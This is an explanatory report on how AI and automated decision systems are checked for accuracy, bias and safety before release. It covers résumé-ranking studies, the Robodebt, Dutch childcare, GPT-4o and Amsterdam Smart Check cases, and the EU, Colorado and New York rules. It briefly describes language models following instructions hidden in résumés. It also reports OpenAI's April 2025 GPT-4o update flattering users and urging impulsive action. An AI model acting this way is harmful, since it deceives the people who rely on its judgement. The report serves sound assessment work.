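# Assessing AI systems for bias, safety and effectiveness before release, and the role of human review and public understanding

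## What is checked before an AI system is released?

Pre-release assessment means any structured check of an AI system before it goes on the market or into use. The checks cover whether the system works, whether it treats groups of people differently, and what harm it could do. Systems that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, who gets a loan or which patient to see first, go through these checks. So do the general-purpose models behind chatbots, though in a different form. The *developer* builds the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it on real cases, such as an employer, a hospital or a government agency.

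This section uses the example of a tool that ranks job applicants. An employer gets 1,000 applications, the tool scores each résumé, and recruiters look only at the applicants with the highest scores. Anyone deciding whether to use the tool has three questions to answer.

A résumé-screening system is *effective* if using it improves the outcome the employer bought it to improve, the quality of the workers hired. Accuracy on test data is narrower and much easier to measure. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with pairs of synthetic résumés in which one candidate had everything the other had, plus one to three further qualifications relevant to the job. They tested nine large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, most models chose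 the better one more than 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, Claude Sonnet 4 did best at 87–93%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 50–59%. Even a perfect score would not show that using the system leads to better hires, and the researchers call their test necessary but not sufficient.

*Bias* is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or errs about them. Whether that difference is unlawful or unfair is a separate question. Bias needs its own test because a tool can be good at spotting talent and still favour one group. When Castleman and colleagues made language models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models tended to pick White men least often. Claude Sonnet 4 showed this pattern even though it was good at finding the stronger résumé. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

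Assessors also look for other ways the system could cause harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticized AI developers for tending to count a system as safe once it does what they intended. Safety engineers ask how a system could harm other people, even when it works exactly as designed. For example, a self-driving car has to get into the correct lane for a turn, but it must also meet a separate requirement not to force other drivers to brake or swerve hard. For the ranking tool, the hazards might include leaked applicant data, one error repeated over thousands of people, and applicants who hide instructions to the AI in their résumés. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that some language models often follow such hidden instructions unless the designers of the surrounding system guard against them. Assessors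 then rate each hazard by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

### Counting right and wrong predictions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and that the tool shortlists 250 people.

| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shortlists | 150 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 250 |
| Tool rejects | 50 (false negatives) | 700 (true negatives) | 750 |
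| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The *base rate* is how common the predicted trait is in the group: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom the tool wrongly flags: 100 / 800 = 12.5%.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the trait whom the tool misses: 50 / 200 = 25%.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who do have the trait: 150 / 250 = 60%.

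The tool is right about 850 people, so a vendor could advertise 85% accuracy. A tool that rejected everybody would score 80%.

The positive predictive value depends on who applies as well as on the tool. It equals *b*(1 − FNR) / [*b*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *b*)FPR], where *b* is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate. If only 10% of applicants would do well and both error rates stay the same, the positive predictive value drops from 60% to 40%.

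Lowering the cut-off score reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and an organisation cannot calculate which error is worse. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, treat this as a choice about values that the organisation has to state. Their example is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false positive may break up a family and a false negative may result in a child's death. In hiring, the employer sees how the people it hired turn out but never learns how the 750 rejected applicants would have done. It will not find any of the 50 good workers in that group unless it deliberately hires some low-ranked applicants.

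### The model and the system around it

A *model* is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The *system* that a job applicant encounters includes the model, its prompt (the written instructions it runs on), the form of the answer, the cut-off score and the recruiter who reads the result. Even a good test of the model leaves most of the system untested.

Roy and colleagues gave four language models the same 210 résumés and varied the kind of answer they asked for. When they removed three required qualifications from one software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When they asked for a plain yes or no, the same model shortlisted both versions every time. In side-by-side comparisons, all four models picked the stronger résumé much more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when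 it came first.

Most checks still cover only the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. As a warning, they describe two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Updated control software had gone into service without adequate review, and the pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

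Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes four things that sales pitches often treat as one: the model's score on a standard test, the output of the product built on the model, the work after a person has reviewed it, and the consequences. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the next. For example, vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. Researchers later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

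Even a sound result about a whole system goes out of date. In September 2025, Facchini asked language models from four companies to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). A year later, two of the models were gone and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias on an identical prompt had changed significantly. For instance, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its earlier size. The companies' commitments ranged from no notice of such changes to six months' notice. The study can't show how common these changes are, because it compared only one model over time, on a venture-capital task, but an employer that rents its model from another company faces the same risk.

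Retesting everything after every change would be impractical, so *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, bases the response on the size of the change and how much each piece of evidence depends on the changed part. If the evidence depends critically on that part, a patch calls for a review, a minor change calls for a new test, and a major change voids the result. If the dependence is peripheral, even a major change calls only for a review.

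A test result for one use of an AI system may not hold for another, even if the software is unchanged. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, the model Gemma 3 12B chose the better candidate 96% of the time for software engineers and 84% for nurse practitioners.

### From intended use to monitoring

Assessment starts with a written statement of what the system is for. Medical device regulators also start from intended use, which, as Raji and colleagues recount, puts a tongue depressor in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. For the ranking tool, the developer would write down which jobs and languages it covers, who sees the ranking, and what happens to people near the bottom. Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly evaluate the risks without stated operating conditions, because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to examine. Dropping the project also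 costs the least at this stage.

Assessors next check the data. A ranking tool often learns from records of past recruiting. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) warn that such records mix up who was qualified, whom recruiters preferred, and whom recruiters happened to see. Assessors also check who is missing from the data. In a worked example by Raji and colleagues, a collection of face photographs looked fairly balanced by sex, but about 78% of the people in it were 45 or younger.

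Testers then try the system in the laboratory on cases that were not used to develop it. They also try to break it and run *matched-profile tests*, which present applicants who differ only in a trait such as sex or race. Testers should fix the pass mark before they see any results. Reynolds gives an invented example in which a law firm will accept defects in at most 3% of AI-drafted memos after lawyers have reviewed them, and wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below that. One defective memo in 200 passes, because the upper bound is 2.35%, while 18 in 200 fails. Two in 200 is inconclusive, because the upper bound is 3.11%, so the firm needs to test more cases.

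Zhao and Wei stress that a better score on old records does not prove better hires, which is why a limited trial with a comparison group is needed. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which some applicants went through the usual screening while others were first invited to an AI-led interview. Only about a quarter of those invited completed it, which no laboratory test would have revealed. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent and left the hiring decisions to human recruiters. Those the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that they were also more likely to stay in the job. These outcomes are much closer to what an employer wants to know than a score on résumé pairs, although an offer is still a recruiter's judgement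 and staying in a job does not mean doing it well.

Somebody then has to decide whether to release the system, release it for fewer uses, send it back, or abandon it. Raji and colleagues imagine a consultancy that approves a smile-detecting photo booth after engineers retrain it on more varied faces. The consultancy stalls or cancels a child-abuse screening tool because it may not be able to reduce the tool's risks enough.

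Monitoring follows release, and some faults appear only then. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the main ones: the cases come to differ from those in the tests, people find uses nobody planned for, and users change their behaviour in response to the system, which then learns from the change. For example, applicants might rewrite their résumés to score higher with the ranking tool.

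Monitoring after release comes too late for people whom a faulty tool has already turned away. Repairs are also harder then, because engineers have to fix a running system quickly and usually cannot retrain the whole model. Developers can prevent a badly chosen purpose or skewed training data only in the early stages.

### Who does the checking

The developer can see the training data, the code and the model's inner workings. The deployer knows its own applicants and jobs, and is the only party that learns how the hires turn out. An outside auditor tends to work from documents and controlled tests. The developer or deployer usually pays the auditor, and how independent that leaves the auditor is disputed. Government agencies can demand records where a law lets them. Academic researchers, journalists and ordinary users mostly give a system inputs and study its outputs. None of them observes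 the whole process from benchmark tests to real-world consequences. Facchini points out that the deployer of a rented model has to answer for the system even though it can't change the system or see when it changes.

This work produces three kinds of document, which people often confuse. An *impact assessment* is a written analysis, usually by the developer or deployer, of whom a system could harm and the plans to prevent that harm. An *audit* examines a system against stated criteria and is done by people who did not build it, though they may work for the same company. A *certification of conformity* is a formal statement that a product meets a fixed standard, and some laws require one before the product can be sold. Certification is rare in the research so far. Of the 58 works on auditing whole AI systems that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 53% describe audits that produce measurements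 and 3% describe audits that produce a standard or certificate. About two-thirds of the 58 propose an audit method without applying an existing one.

### Older models for the practice

Other industries developed most of these practices first. Aerospace engineers have audited how the parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 to show in controlled trials that it works. Makers of medical devices keep a file on every design decision, a practice that grew out of disasters with infusion pumps and injectors. Accountants were slower to adapt, and auditors kept checking by hand "around the computer" after firms computerised their books in the 1950s. Companies were made to build controls into the systems themselves only after a fraud scandal and a new law in the 1970s.

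The best-known early audits of AI came from outsiders, after release. One found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2020 that companies should look for such faults themselves before launch, using a team separate from the one building the product. Their framework has five stages:

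1. *Scoping*: the auditors review the intended use and write a social impact assessment.
2. *Mapping*: they establish who built what, interview the staff, and start a list of possible failures.
3. *Artifact collection*: they gather the documents on the data and the model, and note which ones are missing.
4. *Testing*: they try to provoke the failures on the list.
5. *Reflection*: they compare the results with the company's declared principles and draw up a plan to fix the problems or a case for stopping.

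Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that an audit can become reputation management. They list possible failures using a technique called failure modes and effects analysis, which Khlaaf objects to using on AI. The technique suits hardware parts, which break at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software faults are in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do, so a part-by-part list can miss failures that arise only when the whole system runs.

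## How have released systems failed?

Inquiries, regulators and, in one case, the developer have published detailed accounts of automated systems that went wrong in use. Three of the four systems in this section were used in welfare administration, where an error can cost people money or bring an investigator to their home. The fourth is a chatbot. The checks that organisations made before release ranged from almost none to a long series of tests and reviews.

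### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated rule to claim back welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their income. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran on fixed business rules, and an official inquiry called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Department of Human Services took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as one sum for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. It compared the result with what each person had declared for each fortnight and asked them to explain any difference online. If the person gave no explanation or only confirmed the total, the system treated the average as real income and raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty.

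In an invented example, a person is out of work and on benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly declares no income for that time, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 over the next 13. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight so that they would get help when they had little.

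For years, the department had used the same mismatches only as a reason for an officer to open a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for pay details where necessary. Robodebt was supposed to deal with 866,857 mismatches, mostly without staff.

The overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how little the government checked before launch. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that the debts might also be wrong. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally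 misled colleagues preparing that proposal.

The department ran pilots in 2015 but launched the online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating them. It had not tested the screens with users or consulted any welfare organisation. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to in the pilots got in touch, which should have worried the department because it meant averaging would decide most cases by default. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

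In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Beyond the financial harm, debt collectors pursued people who had never seen the first letter, and the press reported a young man's suicide. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026.

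The recipients were the first to notice the errors. The department had gone from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, and by December 2016 the media were widely reporting wrong debts. That month, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, explained the averaging problem to the minister. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set debts aside because an average could not prove them. The department corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal did not publish.

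The Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules matched the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission referred to it. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that averaging could not establish a debt and a recipient had taken the matter to court.

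The legal check had already produced the right warning in 2014, and officials only had to pass it on to Cabinet. Testing the scheme's accuracy would have been almost as easy. Officers had collected real pay details in thousands of earlier reviews, so the department could have applied the averaging rule to those files and counted the false debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that legal advice accompany such proposals to Cabinet, that agencies open their business rules to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions.

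### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the authority used their data. The authority ran a risk-classification model to find applications that needed closer review. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the model's indicators used the applicant's nationality.

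Any review before release failed to keep nationality out of the model. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the tax authority had no lawful basis for using nationality this way and fined it €2.75 million for this and other violations. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority also still held records of the second nationalities of more than 1.4 million Dutch citizens in May 2018, though it should have removed them in 2014.

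Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a press report, gives the usual figure for the harm. It states that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into debt and poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Because the figure covers the whole scandal, we cannot tell from it how many parents the model flagged, or how many of those it would not have flagged if it had not used nationality. The tax authority also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters, and being on one raised a parent's risk score.

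Two small businesses took their concerns to the regulator. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost their subsidy and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with two nationalities. The regulator's report appeared in 2020, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, later endorsed its conclusions.

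A lawyer reviewing each of the model's inputs would have questioned the use of nationality, but deleting it might not have been enough. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) explains that an apparently neutral input such as a postcode can act as a *proxy* and reintroduce the same bias because it correlates with nationality or ethnicity. The authority would also have had to compare how often the model flagged people of different backgrounds. A count across the whole caseload would very probably have shown the pattern, since one daycare centre could see it among its own customers.

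### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving good advice. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

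The problem came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

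OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

- *Offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- *Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users got the new version, suggested that people liked it.
- *Expert testers* at the company spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

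None of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The A/B test was badly suited to finding it because it measured users' approval, and people tend to approve of agreeable answers. The thumbs-up signal had probably skewed the training for the same reason.

OpenAI put favourable automated tests and A/B results ahead of the unease of testers who had used the model, a decision it has since called wrong. The software developer Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. That criticism is fair, but the testers' warning was vague. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

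Nobody has counted the people harmed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update could reach many people even in a few days. User feedback and the company's monitoring revealed the problem by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

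OpenAI said it was adding a test for sycophancy, the obvious safeguard, to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It said it would offer volunteers an early trial and list known limitations with each update. Its statement included no outside check on whether it keeps these commitments.

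### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more real errors. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age.

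Few public bodies have checked a system so thoroughly. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government website, lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. The city also planned to train its staff not to trust the model too much, since reviewers often defer to machines. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer gave their approval. But the Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, opposed the project. It pointed out in March 2022 that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and called using an algorithm disproportionate. The council persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age.

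Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city measured bias by the *false positive share*, the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the number of people in the group. The false positive rate divides instead by the number who have done nothing wrong. The city then ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

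The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The data scientists responded by reweighting the records of past investigations used to train the model. Among applications with serious errors, they gave less weight to those from non-Western applicants and more to those from Western applicants. They did the reverse for applications without serious errors. The gap almost disappeared, and in the city's internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

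In mid-2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. The model sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The city's own monitoring had caught these problems, but the journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked for. The people harmed were the applicants in the pilot who were investigated needlessly. In November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped the pilot.

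Part of the explanation is that more than half of the past cases in the model's training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was therefore too low, which the city could easily have corrected. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, because the pilot was small. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the rate for women would have been 22% higher. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The project's manager wanted roughly 12 more months of testing, which would have helped to settle the question.

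The pilot was more useful as an assessment than the laboratory tests. The city had decided in advance to judge the model on bias and performance, and it stopped the pilot after a few months because the model fell short on both. The laboratory tests exposed the first model's bias, but the good results after reweighting did not carry over to real applications. The city estimated that the whole project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university news outlet Cursor, argues that discrimination can really be established only once it has occurred. If Weerts is right, assessment has to include a small, closely watched trial, and some of the people in it will be harmed.

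Critics of Smart Check had a different objection, that the city should not judge applicants by data about other people's past behaviour. The Participation Council held this view, as did Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally. He told journalists, in a story republished by the Pulitzer Center, that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Bias testing cannot resolve that objection. The city's elected council could have debated it, but learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

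Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, has the opposite regret. Dropping Smart Check protected applicants from the model's errors, but the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically, and by 2025 the city had postponed its promised report on human bias several times.

### Sorting the failures

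| Case | What happened before full release | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Nobody measured accuracy; the Cabinet proposal left out the legal warning | No check; warning overruled |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Nationality went into the risk model without a lawful basis | No effective check |
| GPT-4o update | Tests measured whether users approved, not whether the model flattered them; testers were uneasy | Wrong check; warning overruled |
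| Smart Check | Laboratory tests looked good after reweighting; a limited pilot did not | Check that stopped the system |

Two of the cases fit more than one type, which matters because the remedies differ. A law requiring an accuracy test and a legal opinion would have helped against Robodebt if officials had reported the results honestly. It would have done little about the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already had plenty of good test results. Wrong checks are common in medicine too. The American health-care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were, and hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis-detection model before outsiders found that it missed most cases.

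More testing does not solve the problem when someone overrules a warning, because the information already exists. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the alderman who received the bad results had the power to stop the project and expected to answer for them in public. The alderman told the city council that an algorithm with enormous bias would have been very difficult to defend.

Four cases are too few to show how often each type of failure occurs, and known failures are not a random sample. Robodebt is well documented because a new government had promised an inquiry, which obtained more than 958,000 documents. Lighthouse Reports got Amsterdam's files immediately, but in other investigations it had fought for over a year to get similar material. Faults can also go unrecorded for years if agencies don't check for them. Rotterdam told Lighthouse's reporters that it had never run code to test whether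 its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Successful checks are even harder to count. If a developer drops a hiring tool at the design stage, or an engineer corrects a skewed data set before launch, no one is harmed and the developer usually has no reason to publish anything. Smart Check is an exception because the city listed it in a public register and opened its files to journalists.

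## Which laws require checks on systems that decide about people?

Amsterdam decided for itself how to test Smart Check for bias and which results would end the project. Several laws now limit what developers and deployers can decide for themselves, or soon will. The laws differ most in timing, as some require a check before anyone uses the system, while others give people rights after a decision has gone against them.

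### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on two groups of *high-risk* systems. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices and lifts. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act, most of which involve decisions about people: hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

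Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to go through these steps:

1. *Risk management*: the developer lists the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It tests the system against measures and thresholds it has set beforehand, and keeps the analysis up to date for as long as the system is in use.
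2. *Data governance*: the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The developer looks for biases in the data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and corrects them.
3. *Accuracy and robustness*: the system must be accurate enough for its purpose and able to withstand faults and attacks. The developer states the accuracy figures in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum.
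4. *Documentation and oversight*: the developer compiles a technical file, builds in automatic logging, and designs the system so that people can oversee it, as Article 14 requires.
5. *Conformity assessment*: someone checks that the developer has met all these requirements. The developer then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on other regulated products, and enters systems on the list of uses in an EU database.

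For nearly all the listed uses, the developer does the assessment. Of these uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor, and their developers may still do the assessment themselves if they have fully followed official technical standards. AI in products goes through the product's own assessment procedure, which for many medical devices involves an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

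Some deployers must also write a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before first use. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that buys a hiring tool is exempt. Deployers that are covered describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They send the results to the national supervisory authority.

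Under the Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

### The delay, and the new rule on sensitive data

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The official reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

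Developers whose systems are already on the market when the duties begin can also keep selling the same type and model without extra obligations until they significantly change the design. A vendor that launches a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a conformity assessment. Under the 2024 Act, systems meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if their design had not changed. The exemption is hard to apply to a tool built on a rented language model because, as Facchini found, such a model can start behaving differently under the same name even if the vendor has changed nothing in its own product.

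The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to look for bias. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. But comparing how often a tool rejects people of different ethnic origins requires knowing or estimating their origins. The 2024 Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems and to developers and deployers of other AI, so an employer could check a ranking tool on its own applicants. This permission already applies, unlike the high-risk duties.

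Article 4a sets strict conditions for using sensitive data. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It may not give any other party access to them, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. For the organisations it newly covers, Article 4a permits bias testing but explicitly does not require it.

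### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The 2024 law required developers and deployers to use *reasonable care* to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which roughly means unlawful bias. It also required most deployers to run a risk-management programme and write an impact assessment for each high-risk system, repeating the assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, the measures used to judge its performance, and the risk of discrimination. The law also required deployers to tell the state's attorney general if they discovered discrimination.

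The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has none of these, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, though many insurers and health-care organisations are largely exempt. It covers tools whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. It includes software that does not learn from data, so its definition is in this respect wider than the EU's.

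People affected by such a tool get four rights:

- *Notice*: the deployer tells people that it uses the tool. A prominent public notice or a link is enough.
- *Explanation*: within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer describes the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language. The person can then ask for the tool's name and version and for the types and sources of personal data used.
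- *Correction*: the person can have wrong facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.
- *Human review*: the person can ask for a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, consider the original evidence, have the power to change the decision, and not simply default to the tool's output.

The 2024 law already included these rights to notice, correction and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. It also required the deployer to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new act requires a description of the decision and the tool's role, which could be much less informative, depending partly on the attorney general's rules.

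The new act does not require anyone to test a tool for accuracy or bias. Developers must tell deployers about known limitations and risks, but a developer that has tested little will know of few. Existing discrimination law gives both developers and deployers a reason to test. Courts are to divide the fault between them, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that the act voids contract clauses that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to the other party.

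The new rights can be enforced only by the attorney general, who must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general's office must adopt detailed rules by January 1 and published a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before they had to comply. The office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but the Chamber wants them to have at least twelve months. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

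A court challenge to the 2024 law is also unresolved. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, making six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). xAI argued, among other things, that the law's rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's views. The federal Justice Department joined the case. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025.

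On April 27 the court suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI was to file a new motion, and if necessary an amended complaint, within 28 days of final rules or a replacement law. The case was still open on June 1, according to Gibson's summary, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the new act too, but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the start date. None of these steps decided whether a state may require developers to prevent discriminatory outputs, the core of xAI's complaint.

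### New York City, Canada and US federal agencies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

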